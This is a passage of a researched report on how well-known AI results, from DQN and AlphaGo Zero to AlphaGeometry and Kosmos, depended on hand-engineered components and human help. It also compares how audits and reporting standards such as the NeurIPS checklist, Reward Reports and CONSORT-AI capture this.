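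AlphaGeometry2 changed several components at once. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader geometric language, an engine over 300 times faster, a language model based on Gemini, and several searches that share the facts they prove. On a larger set of 50 problems, the score rose from 27 to 42, and the new engine alone solved 16. One intermediate version with what the paper calls the "AG1 setup" solved 38, but that result is not enough to divide the improvement among the changes.

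The search code evidently matters a great deal. Without it, the new models solved two of 26 problems that needed extra constructions when limited to their likeliest suggestion, and nine when allowed 32 varied suggestions. The full system solved 26 more problems than its engine did alone. But training helped very quickly. After 250 steps, one model with the engine and a basic search solved 27 of the 50 problems.

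*Euclid-Omni* (2026) also suggests that a hybrid system can perform well with relatively little training data. Its system solved 22 of the original 30 problems after training on 100,000 examples, compared with AlphaGeometry's 100 million.

### Simple loops and elaborate harnesses

Researchers now run similar tests on systems that prove theorems with general language models. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent, solved nine open Erdős problems. According to *Eureka* (2026), a basic loop in which a model writes a proof and the Lean checker returns its errors solved the same nine without the agent's elaborate harness, though it was more expensive on the hardest ones.

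*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that search for mathematical bounds by rewriting programs. Simple and complex methods did about equally well when they searched the same space of possible answers. The choice of space mattered far more than the choice of method, and expert knowledge in the prompts could make a search look more efficient than it was.

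Simple versions don't always match the full system. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), a basic loop with no tools did worse on one mathematical constant, even with three times the budget. The full system had found a new criterion in a single iteration.

### How these experiments go wrong

Researchers often put more effort into their own system than into the baseline. Trinh and colleagues gave Wu's method up to 48 hours per problem and reported that it solved ten, but Sinha and colleagues used it to solve 15 in minutes with their own translations of the problems. The bias can also favour a critic. Duan and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 409 problems with a much narrower search than the original, to fit their time limit. It solved 43%, compared with 50% for random constructions, but might have done better with its usual search.

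*Eureka* reports that restarting from saved work raised the system's score on two sets of olympiad problems from 5 to 22 out of 24. Restarting also gave the system more time, so a fair test would compare it with fresh attempts that used the same amount of computation.

Too few runs can reverse a ranking. In one run of Liu's experiment, a harness without memory scored 0.254, well above the 0.210 for the full five-part harness. Over ten runs, the harness without memory averaged 0.170, slightly below the full harness. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues warned in a draft of their guide to running such experiments that even a dozen runs may be too few if the results are skewed or fall into separate clusters.

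An ablation on a small model may not predict a component's effect on a larger one. Adding self-criticism to tools lowered the score of Liu's 8-billion-parameter model from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.369 to 0.441. The larger model's result comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence that the effect changes with scale. A laboratory that tests a component on a small model should say so, and should not assume that the effect will be the same on a larger one.

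Some components shape the learned part during training, so removing them afterwards does not remove their full contribution. AlphaGeometry's engine generated all 100 million proofs that its language model learned from, so switching the engine off during a test would leave its influence in the model's weights. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-4, which had not been trained on these proofs, the system solved only 15 problems, one more than the engine alone. The two models differ in many other ways, but the result suggests that the engine also contributed a lot through the training data. Measuring that contribution properly would require training the same model on proofs from another source. Measuring the contribution of a shaped reward would also require retraining, this time without the reward.

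### When a laboratory owes an ablation

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish demonstrations of impressive engineered systems, which show what is possible, from scientific studies, which test a falsifiable hypothesis and control for other explanations. They value both but warn that confusing the two does harm.

By this distinction, a laboratory that announces only that its system beat a champion or solved 25 problems is reporting a demonstration. It should disclose the system's components, but it does not need to provide an ablation, because the result is real whichever component was responsible. It does need one if it says why the system succeeded, for example by crediting self-play or a new training method. The claim "our language model made the difference" is a hypothesis, which can be tested by scoring the engine without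 the model.

Many useful tests need no retraining. A team could replace a program that picks heroes in Dota 2 with random picks, or run a harness with a simpler model. Repeating months of training may be too expensive, which is a good reason not to run a full factorial experiment on a system like OpenAI Five. Where only retraining would settle the question, the laboratory can report a small ablation and say that it was small, or leave the causal claim out of the announcement.

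## How often well-known results relied on such components

Nobody appears to have counted how many headline AI results relied on hand-engineered components, or how many announcements left them out. The closest thing to a review across laboratories is *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), in which Canaan, Salge and colleagues compared what researchers and journalists had written about programs for backgammon, chess, Go, StarCraft and Dota 2. They asked whether contests between people and programs are fair, which depends partly on what designers supply, such as the processed inputs that OpenAI Five received. They gave no totals and warned that their examples were not a "statistically representative sample".

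Three audits from 2026 did count disclosures, but in research papers and not in laboratories' announcements.

### What the audits counted

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined the papers and public code for twelve well-known tests of language models. Eight are tests for agents, and four are older tests with fixed questions. One auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields: the exact benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. Every zero was for an omission, and the auditor found no false statements.

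The low average is weaker evidence of hidden engineering than it sounds. A paper could get full marks for its harness only if it included a digest, a code that identifies the exact software environment. Without one, even a paper that explained every scripted decision could lose half the marks. None of the eight agent papers included a digest, so seven of them scored 0.5 even though they described their harness and tools in some form.

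In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores, the harness field, which doesn't apply to the older tests, slightly raises the agent papers' average, although they suggest the opposite. Without the field, the average would be 0.36. The gap between the agent papers and the older tests comes from costs, version details and failure counts, which are weak evidence of who made the decisions. The audit also contains no company announcements. The auditor tried to include the post that introduced SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but the website blocked access.

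Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, address the question more directly because they recorded where people enter the work. They screened 125 papers on "AI scientists", systems that automate some or all of the research process, and analyzed 24 runnable systems in detail. Developers had released code for 20 of the 24 (83%). They had released random seeds or execution traces, which help outsiders reproduce or inspect a run, for only nine (38%).

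For 21 of the 24 systems (88%), the developers disclosed at least one point where a person gives input. The other three run without human input once started, so their developers had none to disclose. The 88% is the closest figure to a measured rate of reliance on people, but the input ranges from naming a topic to approving every step. It is more worrying that in eight papers the developers did not disclose how they had selected the results, since readers can't tell whether the output is typical.

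One person did most of this coding as well. A second coder checked ten systems using only abstracts and agreed with the first on nine of ten labels for released material, but only six of ten for the selection of results. The figures for code and traces are therefore more reliable than the figure for selection.

The largest audit, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), used a language model to find and code 18,574 academic papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. Among 3,052 papers with usable full text, 36 (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied. About 72% described how they had prompted the model, but of the papers that tested a model capable of using tools, only 5.6% disclosed whether it had any. A reader drawing up an ownership map for nearly any of these papers would have to guess what to write about tools.

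A paper that doesn't mention tools may not have used any. Gringras and Salahshoor are also mainly concerned with the opposite error, in which researchers test an old model with little support and draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Their audit shows that authors often don't report the harness, even when they have no product to promote. None of the three audits compares a headline claim with how the work was divided between learned and hand-engineered components, so readers have to make that comparison case by case.

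### Learning "from scratch" at Atari and Go

In February 2015 DeepMind announced DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) wrote in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN worked "only with the raw screen pixels, set of available actions and game score". DQN outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of the games.

Training also used a fourth piece of information, the loss of a life. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of research with these games, explains that DQN's developers ended each training episode when the player lost a life. This can teach a program to avoid dying, because the program earns nothing after a death. Fixed code also reduced every reward to −1, 0 or 1, merged pairs of frames so that flickering objects stayed visible, and repeated each chosen action for several frames.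 The developers described all this in the methods section of their paper, but the announcement does not mention it.

The life signal probably wasn't the reason for DQN's success, since later researchers found that it can make a program play worse. Limiting the rewards may have mattered more. One of DeepMind's main claims was that DQN used the same settings for every game, which is easier when rewards are on a common scale because scores vary enormously between Atari games. The word "only" is slightly inaccurate, but the learned policy still chose the actions from the pixels, so the ownership condition holds for playing the games.

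AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its networks first learned from human games, and it chose moves with tree search, a hand-engineered procedure that explores possible moves and the replies to them. DeepMind's paper that year mentioned the human games in its abstract and compared versions of AlphaGo with parts of the search removed.

DeepMind made a much stronger claim for the next version, AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) makes the claim in its title, and its abstract says that AlphaGo Zero learned without human data, guidance or "domain knowledge beyond game rules". Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in the announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that the program started from random play and, after three days of playing itself, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. They also disclosed that earlier versions had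 used some hand-engineered features, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

The exception for rules covers quite a lot. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, list what AlphaGo Zero received: the legal moves in each position, the conditions for ending a game and a scoring method. Gary Marcus, who later criticised the robot-hand announcement, argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that DeepMind had also built in the tree search, network layers that recognise a pattern anywhere on the board, and code that exploits the board's symmetries.

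A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, which gives eight equivalent versions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight and also rotated or reflected positions at random during its search. The new program, AlphaZero, did neither and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. The symmetry code was evidently not essential, but the match does not measure how much it contributed, because the team had also changed how the program generated its training games and stopped tuning the search for Go.

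Marcus's point about the tree search is stronger, because both programs kept it and it helped choose every move in a match. DeepMind did disclose it, and most readers would not call a general search method human knowledge of Go. But DeepMind also used the phrase "tabula rasa", or blank slate, in both the announcement and the abstract, which is hard to defend for a program that starts with the rules and a search procedure. Marcus considered DQN closer to a blank slate because it had neither. DeepMind's later MuZero learned its own model of how a game works, but it still used tree search.

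Quanta Magazine's 2017 headline "Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own" was wrong, because people had designed the way AlphaGo Zero learns. The article itself was careful to say that the program started with no knowledge of Go strategy. An accurate headline would have been "Given the rules of Go and a search procedure, AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions and suggest moves without human games".

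### Flags, plasma, diplomacy and diamonds

DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2019 that its agents had reached human level at Capture the Flag, a team contest in the video game Quake III Arena. Because winning a match is a sparse reward, the agents also used the points that the game awards for events such as picking up a flag. People supplied the list of events, and training adjusted how much each event counted toward an agent's internal reward. The abstract mentions both the points and the internal rewards, and DeepMind showed that agents trained without the internal rewards did worse.

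In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center announced a learned controller for a tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot gas, or plasma, in a magnetic field. The abstract of their Nature paper says that the system learns autonomously to command all the magnetic coils. However, a conventional controller started each plasma and handed over to the learned policy at a set time, which the paper explains in its main text but not in its abstract. This omission matters little for the claim that the policy controlled the plasma, but it does matter for the abstract's claim that the system produced the plasma. People also wrote the rewards that defined each target plasma shape.

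Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A language model trained on human games wrote its messages. A planning algorithm predicted the other players' moves and chose the moves that the messages had to support, and filters blocked nonsensical or unwise messages. The paper's title clearly attributes the result to "combining language models with strategic reasoning". Someone who heard only that a language model had mastered Diplomacy would credit the language model with the planning too. Meta tested some of the parts separately.

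DreamerV3, a learning algorithm from 2023, was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft "from scratch without human data or curricula", according to the paper's abstract. It had no human games to copy and no sequence of easier tasks. However, a player has to make a series of tools before mining a diamond, and DreamerV3 earned a reward for each of 12 milestones, from collecting a log to obtaining the diamond, so it did not discover by itself which tools were worth making. It could also craft an item with a single action instead of arranging the ingredients, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game. The paper discloses these changes outside the abstract.

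### What contributions statements reveal

Many papers end with a statement of what each author did. Authors want credit for their work, so these statements can reveal human help that the headline leaves out.

*Kosmos* (2025) is subtitled "An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery". Its contributions statement credits ten people with providing, curating and pre-processing the datasets for its case studies, and six with designing the methods of those studies and evaluating the discoveries. Most readers would expect people to supply the data but might not expect them to have prepared it, and that preparation can determine what there is to find.

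*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Several authors report reading and validating "many AI-generated papers to select submissions", and checking the code. Because people chose which papers to submit, an acceptance would not show what the system usually produces, even if it wrote every submitted paper by itself.

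### Seventeen results compared

The table covers 17 results announced between 2015 and 2026. Each was prominent or publicly disputed, and each is documented well enough to identify a hand-engineered component or some human help. Each row gives the component or help that bears most on the headline claim. "Headline" means the developers named it in the title, the abstract or the opening of the announcement. "Body" means they disclosed it elsewhere in their own documents, including methods sections and appendices.

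| Result | Component or human help | First disclosed | Contribution measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | Life signal and simplified rewards | Body | Partly, by others |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Human games and tree search | Headline | Partly |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Code for the board's symmetries | Body | Partly, through AlphaZero |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Shaped reward and scripts | Body | Partly (reward only) |
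| Capture the Flag, 2019 | Points for intermediate events | Headline | Yes |
| Robot hand, 2019 | Cube solver and sensors in the cube | Body | Partly (sensors only) |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | Human games | Headline | Yes |
| AlphaChip, 2021 | Rough layout from a commercial program | Later, in code where outsiders noticed it | Yes, with conflicting results |
| Tokamak control, 2022 | Conventional controller that started the plasma | Body | No |
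| Cicero, 2022 | Planning algorithm | Headline | Partly |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | Milestone rewards and easier crafting | Body | No |
| AlphaGeometry, 2024 | Deduction engine | Headline | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro at Pokémon, 2025 | Harness that described the screen and kept a map | Body (the harness developer's page) | No |
| Gemini Deep Think at the Olympiad, 2025 | Selected solutions and hints | Body | Partly (a researcher's remark) |
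| Kosmos, 2025 | Datasets prepared by people | Body | No |
| Cursor's browser, 2026 | Existing software libraries | By outsiders, from the public code | No |
| The AI Scientist, 2026 | People chose which papers to submit | Body | No |

The table could only include results that relied on such a component or on human help, so the fact that all 17 did is almost no evidence of how common this is. Results without either would also be hard to find, because human design is often built into the test itself, and a team that sets a record on such a test relies on that design even if it adds none of its own. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024), researchers removed the task-specific design from standard simulated robot tasks. On one task with a robot hand, the total reward fell from 38,777 to 21,530 without the designed action space, and to 2,114 without the designed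 observations.

In 12 of the 17 cases, the developers left the listed item out of the headline. In 10 of those 12, it appeared in their own papers, posts or project pages. The other two are AlphaChip, whose paper did not mention the commercial program, and Cursor's browser, whose announcement did not mention the libraries. Both items were visible in public code, so neither case was complete nondisclosure.

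Of the 17 results, four have a full measurement of the component's contribution, seven have a partial one, and six have none. All five teams that named the component in the headline measured at least part of its effect, so the six unmeasured results are all among the other 12. This may be because a team that presents a component as part of its method has a reason to test it, but five cases are very few.

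The count of 12 depends heavily on the rule for choosing one item per row. Someone could reasonably reduce it to nine by excusing AlphaGo Zero, because the symmetries follow from the rules of Go, and the tokamak controller and Kosmos, because their omissions are minor. If every unmentioned component counted, all 17 results would qualify. AlphaGo's abstract leaves out the system's hand-engineered features, and AlphaGeometry's leaves out the people who translated the problems. The count also treats a piece of symmetry code the same as the sensors that supplied the robot hand's best results.

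### Why the count is not a rate

The 17 cases are not a random sample, so 12 out of 17 (71%) is not a reliable estimate of how often AI announcements leave out something important. There is no complete list of headline results to sample from. A confidence interval would not help, because it accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. Google or DeepMind had a part in 11 of the cases, so they are also not independent, and the table partly reflects how one company writes its papers and announcements.

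The share of announcements that left something out of the headline is probably higher in this table than among well-known results in general. The robot hand, AlphaChip and Cursor's browser are included largely because critics objected to them. An announcement that described its components plainly would have attracted less argument and been easier to overlook.

By contrast, the table may undercount omissions from the paper or post itself, because it can't include components that nobody has discovered or results whose developers published too little to fill in a row. OpenAI's model for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad is missing because too little was published. In both cases where the paper or post omitted the item, outsiders found it by reading public code, which many companies never release.

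A proper estimate would require a random sample of all capability announcements from a fixed group of laboratories over a fixed period. Two people would code each announcement separately, without knowing whether anyone had disputed it. They would need a "cannot tell" category, because counting unclear cases as free of hand-engineering would favor the laboratories that publish least.

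## What research reporting standards ask for

An estimate of that kind would be easier if authors had to report hand-engineered components in a fixed place. Conferences, journals and groups of researchers have written many reporting standards for machine learning, mostly to help others repeat an experiment or judge a system's risks. Few of the items in these standards cover which parts of a system were learned.

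To compare the standards, a reader can check whether each one makes authors report:

1. the reward
2. limits on the action space
3. scripted parts, including outside software
4. help from people
5. the harness

It also matters whether authors must do so where they make the headline claim, because most readers never see an appendix.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, includes a checklist of 16 questions in its paper template (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors must answer each question with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The conference rejects papers that lack the checklist and publishes the answers with the papers it accepts.

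Item 1 comes closest to the ownership condition. Authors answer whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". According to the guidance, they should also state important assumptions and limitations there, and reviewers will view a "no" answer unfavorably.

But this item compares the claim with the whole paper, not with the learned component. Suppose OpenAI had submitted its robot-hand paper with the claim "our system solves a Rubik's cube". OpenAI could honestly have answered "yes", because the system included the Kociemba solver. A reviewer could still object that the abstract credited training with the solver's work, but the guidance doesn't mention that problem or titles.

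Several other items could bring a component to light:

| Item | What authors must report | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Whatever others need to reproduce the main results, as far as it affects the main claims | Any component that changes the result |
| 6 | "all the training and test details" needed to understand the results | Rewards and action limits, though the examples given are data splits, hyperparameters (settings that people choose) and the optimizer |
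| 8 | Computing resources, including whether failed or preliminary experiments used more | Unreported attempts |
| 12 | The creators, versions and licences of existing code, data and models | Outside software |
| 14 | Instructions and pay for crowdworkers and human subjects | Some human help |
| 16 | Language models that are an "important, original, or non-standard component" of the method | Part of a harness |

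Item 12 would have covered the commercial program behind AlphaChip's rough layouts, although the item is meant to make authors give credit and respect licences. Item 14 would not cover the OpenAI staff who suggested which proof strategies to retry at First Proof, since they were neither crowdworkers nor research subjects. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to use the experimental setup section to describe the models that item 16 covers. Neither the checklist nor the handbook covers how decisions are divided between the harness and the model.

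Authors may put full experimental details in the appendix or the code. But under the template, the appendix is "optional reading" for reviewers, and the paper must stand on its own. OpenAI Five's paper would meet this requirement because its main text mentions the scripts and the shaped reward.

A justified "no" on the NeurIPS checklist is generally not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. This removes some of the penalty for disclosure that worries mathematicians who use AI. But "N/A" can mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available. The difference matters for a hand-engineered component, and readers can tell which is meant only from the written justification.

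A false answer is riskier. The handbook's code of ethics calls for enough information to reproduce the results, and NeurIPS may respond to a violation of the code by revoking the paper's publication or informing the authors' institutions. It is unclear whether the organisers would do either over an undisclosed script.

The broader checklist that NeurIPS (2021) introduced borrows, in places word for word, from Joelle Pineau's earlier Machine Learning Reproducibility checklist. Its items include a clear description of the algorithm, the range of settings the authors tried and the number of runs. Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that NeurIPS made the earlier checklist part of paper submission in 2019, together with a policy on sharing code and a challenge to reproduce published results.

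Reproducibility is a different goal from correct attribution. Someone who reran OpenAI Five with its item scripts and got the same win rate would have reproduced the result without learning how much the scripts contributed. The two goals overlap when a missing component stops others from repeating the work, as happened with AlphaChip.

### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors proposed the format in 2019, with sections on the model's intended use, its training and test data, and its performance for different groups of people. A developer could describe a shaped reward in the model details section, which covers the training algorithm. The format has no place for a harness, because the card describes only the model.

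That is a serious limitation for systems with several parts. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, consider Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, which combines several models with separate safety classifiers. They argue that a card for each classifier would explain very little, since each one's performance depends on other parts and on user feedback. The format works well for a single program, such as the original model-card paper's example of one that detects smiles in photographs.

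The large laboratories publish longer documents, usually called system cards, with their new models. These concentrate on safety tests and often describe the prompts and tools behind a particular score. But system cards have no common template, so apart from any legal duties, each laboratory decides what to include. It can explain its harness fully for one test and barely mention it for the next.

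### Reward Reports

Reward Reports come closest to asking for what an ownership map contains. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted regulators and other outsiders to be able to examine what a system was optimizing for, and recommended the reports for overseeing reinforcement learning in safety-critical settings.

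Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, then published a full template with six sections:

| Section | What designers report |
|---|---|
| System details | Who built and runs the system, its dates, and a contact |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures inside and outside the reward, known failures, and why they chose learning over alternatives such as "hand-designed policies" |
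| Institutional interface | Who is affected, whether the system explains its decisions, and how people can contest them |
| Implementation | The reward, observations, actions, measurements, algorithm, data, limitations and engineering tricks |
| Evaluation | How designers tested the system, what they found, and how far the results apply in use |
| System maintenance | When designers will revise the report, and a log of changes |

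The implementation section is the most useful for checking a claim about learning. Under reward details, designers must answer "How was the reward function engineered?" and say whether they tuned it to produce a specific behaviour and how they scaled its terms. To meet this requirement, OpenAI would have had to list all 21 entries of the Dota 2 reward and explain the lane penalty.

Another item covers how designers measured the components of the reward and the observations. For the robot hand, a complete answer would have included the sensors inside the cube and the motion-capture system that located the fingertips. The item on engineering tricks is broader: "Are there any design elements that have a surprisingly strong impact on performance?" One of its examples is a hard-coded curriculum, a fixed sequence of training tasks.

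In the evaluation section, designers are asked to compare how the system behaves under different observations or actions "if applicable". This is close to asking for an ablation, but the qualifier makes the comparison easy to skip.

The template has no separate item for scripted sub-policies, outside software or expert advice. A conscientious designer would probably mention an item-buying script under engineering tricks. But a designer who did not find the script's effect surprising could omit it and still answer the question.

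#### A completed report on traffic control

Gilbert and colleagues include four completed examples. The most detailed concerns an imagined deployment of Project Flow, a real research project that uses reinforcement learning to manage traffic. In the example, a learned policy advises self-driving cars near a California freeway exit so that they smooth out stop-and-go traffic. With the designers' settings filled in, its reward at each step is

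$$R = 25 - |25 - u| - 0.1 \sum_{k} \max(0,\; 1 - g_k)$$

Here 25 metres per second is the desired traffic speed and $u$ is the actual speed. The gap between self-driving car $k$ and the vehicle ahead is $g_k$ seconds, and the policy loses reward when the gap falls below one second. The designers gave this penalty a weight of 0.1. The first term is a constant reward for every step, which discourages collisions because a collision ends the simulation.

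A reader can use these numbers to work out what the designers cared about. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and ten of the cars follow half a second behind the vehicle in front, the reward is $25 - 5 - 0.1 \times 10 \times 0.5 = 19.5$. Slow traffic lowers the reward by 5 points and close following lowers it by only 0.5, so the designers gave speed much more weight than distance.

The entry on the environment shows which component makes each decision almost as clearly as an ownership map would. The policy receives each car's speed and lane, the speeds of the vehicles ahead and behind, and the gaps to them. It recommends an acceleration within fixed limits. The car's own software keeps control and might not follow the recommendation exactly. When too many cars try to join, a fixed rule queues the extra ones.

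The change log records that the designers extended the controlled stretch of road from 500 to 800 metres after the policy performed worse on the road than in simulation. The deployment is imaginary, but a log like this would suit real cases such as Gemini's first Pokémon run, where the developer kept changing the harness during the game.

#### What the other examples leave blank

The four examples differ greatly in how well they answer the question about engineering tricks:

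| System | Answer on engineering tricks |
|---|---|
| Project Flow (imagined deployment) | No tricks used to fix a problem with diesel vehicles, and no other surprising effects |
| MovieLens, a film recommendation site | A detailed account of how the site handles new users |
| BlenderBot 3 | Blank |
| MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program | "Not documented" |

The MovieLens answer shows how this item can reveal hand-engineered solutions to a problem the learned component could not solve by itself. The site cannot make reliable recommendations until it knows a user's tastes, so its designers ask new users to choose among groups of films. In early versions, new users rated films from pages of ten, with nine picked at random and one taken from a hand-designed list of recognisable titles.

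The BlenderBot report discloses, under known failure modes, that the chatbot gives a scripted reply if a safety filter flags the conversation. Someone who read only the implementation section would miss this. That section's environment entry reads "Online environment, personal computers" and does not describe the observations or actions.

The MuZero report also covers AlphaGo and AlphaZero, so it mistakenly describes several systems as one. It calls tree search and self-play crucial but omits AlphaGo Zero's code for the symmetries of the Go board.

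Gilbert and colleagues had to rely largely on what DeepMind had published, so the gaps are not all their fault. Writing "Not documented" is still better than leaving a blank, because it shows readers that the information is missing. Even when a template covers the right topics, developers have to supply the information.

#### Adoption

Reward Reports appear to have been little used. The project's website lists no company or agency that uses the format, and it still describes the 2022 white paper as recent. The project held a workshop at a reinforcement-learning conference, where participants could try the template and criticise it. *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a lesson in a free online course from Hugging Face, also teaches the format, but it was written by Nathan Lambert, one of the format's inventors. He notes that many important systems are inside private companies with little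 regulation, which leaves the public to document them.

Mehta and colleagues, who include the lead author of the Reward Reports paper, concede that the reports cannot track a system's performance on key measures over time. They suggest adding standard benchmarks and a way to collect users' comments. This would help people monitor a deployed system, but the form would take more work to complete, and few developers seem to fill it in now. For a one-time announcement, the report's implementation section alone would cover most of what a reader needs.

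### Why clinical standards ask about people

Two medical standards require more detail about human help than most machine learning standards do. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends the usual reporting rules for clinical trials to treatments that involve AI. Authors must state in the title or abstract that the treatment involves AI and what it is for. In the methods section, they must identify the software version, explain how they selected its input data, and report whether people helped handle that data and what expertise they needed. They must also explain how the system's output contributed to clinical decisions.

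CONSORT-AI's item on input data would suit many announcements outside medicine. A similar rule would have required the AlphaProof team to report the expertise needed to translate the Olympiad problems, and the Kosmos team to report the expertise needed to prepare the datasets.

DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians first use an AI system with real patients. Authors must describe how often users disagreed with the system, who made the final decision and how, and any changes to the system during the study.

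Medical reporting standards include these questions because a trial tests the software and its users together. A program that finds tumours accurately will not help patients if doctors ignore it, and a mediocre one may look good if experienced doctors correct its mistakes. The form of the advice can also matter. Gilbert and colleagues cite research in which clinicians were more likely to accept a wrong recommendation if it came with a paragraph of reasoning. A hospital that wants the same results therefore needs to know what the people in the trial did. Medical journals also had reporting rules long before AI, so these standards could add items to a system that editors already used.

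The clinical standards are weaker on how a system was built. Neither has an item on rewards or action spaces, since both concern a finished product. A trial report could follow CONSORT-AI closely without disclosing that fixed rules made most of the software's decisions.

### Standards for scientists, safety tests and journals

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their co-authors published REFORMS in 2024 for scientists who use machine learning in fields such as medicine and political science. Its most relevant item concerns leakage, which occurs when a model receives information it should not have. Authors must justify each input as legitimate for the task. Under this requirement, the AlphaChip team would have had to explain why a program for placing blocks received coordinates for every block. However, REFORMS is mainly for models that make predictions and offers little guidance on agents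 that act.

STREAM, a voluntary standard from 2025, covers the tests of chemical and biological risk that AI companies describe in their model reports. It addresses the harness more directly than the other standards do, because it asks companies to report how they drew out the model's abilities, including their prompts and tools. The concern was that a company might test a dangerous model with a poor harness and declare it safe. The same information would show whether a good harness had made a weak model look capable, but STREAM does not cover announcements about games, mathematics or programming.

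Nature requires authors to give its editors and reviewers any new code central to a paper's main claims, and to state how readers can obtain it. This rule is strong for finding scripts because reviewers can read them, but it doesn't guarantee that the paper will mention them. For example, the AlphaChip paper's reviewers may have known about the commercial program that its readers could not see.

### The requirements compared

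In this table, "yes" means the standard has an item on the subject. "Indirectly" means a full answer to a more general item should cover it. The last column concerns the abstract, title or introduction, and "partly" means authors must qualify or describe the claim there but need not name the components behind it.

| Standard | Reward | Action limits | Scripted parts | Human help | Harness | At the headline claim |
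|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Crowdworkers and subjects only | Indirectly | Partly |
| Pineau's checklist | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
| Model cards | Indirectly | No | No | No | No | No |
| System cards | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Often, for some tests | No |
| Reward Reports | Yes | Yes | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No |
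| REFORMS | Indirectly | No | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | No |
| CONSORT-AI | No | No | Indirectly | Yes | Indirectly | Partly |
| DECIDE-AI | No | No | Indirectly | Yes | Indirectly | Partly |
| STREAM | No | No | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| Nature's code policy | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | Indirectly | No |

No standard has a direct item on all five subjects, and none has one on scripted parts. Enforcement is also uneven:

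| Standard | Who enforces it | What can happen on breach |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Reviewers and conference organisers | Rejection if the checklist is missing; stronger penalties for violating the code of ethics |
| Pineau's checklist | NeurIPS, from 2019 | Its successor's rules now apply there |
| Model cards | Usually nobody | Usually nothing |
| System cards | The laboratory itself | Nothing, apart from any legal penalty |
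| Reward Reports | Nobody | Nothing |
| REFORMS | Any journal that chooses to adopt it | Up to the journal |
| CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI | Journals that endorse them | Editors can ask for changes or reject the paper |
| STREAM | Nobody | Public criticism at most |
| Nature's code policy | Nature's editors | Refusal to publish, or a public notice or correction afterwards |

The most detailed questions about rewards are therefore in an optional format, while the standards with real penalties mostly use general questions.

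### What falls outside the standards

Almost none of these rules apply to blog posts, videos or press releases. NeurIPS asks for a short, plain-language summary of each accepted paper for the public, but its guidance doesn't ask that summary to include the assumptions and limitations that item 1 requires in the abstract. It also warns that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review may be a violation, because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote it. A company can follow both rules and still claim on its own website that training produced what a script does.

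The worst omissions among the well-known cases were often in these places, such as the robot-hand video and OpenAI's post about its Dota 2 victory. Cursor announced its browser in a blog post, so no conference or journal had any say over the wording.

The standards also barely cover the selection of results. Item 8 of the NeurIPS checklist can reveal that a team ran more experiments than it reported, but only through the computing resources those experiments used. It has no question about how many outputs people looked at before choosing the one in the paper. The interaction cards that Feng and colleagues proposed for mathematics cover human help in far more detail, but they are voluntary.

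Simply telling authors to disclose more may not work. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences already have disclosure rules for the opposite kind of help, where researchers use AI to write papers or code. The field's four major societies also have policies, but none specifies what details a disclosure must contain.

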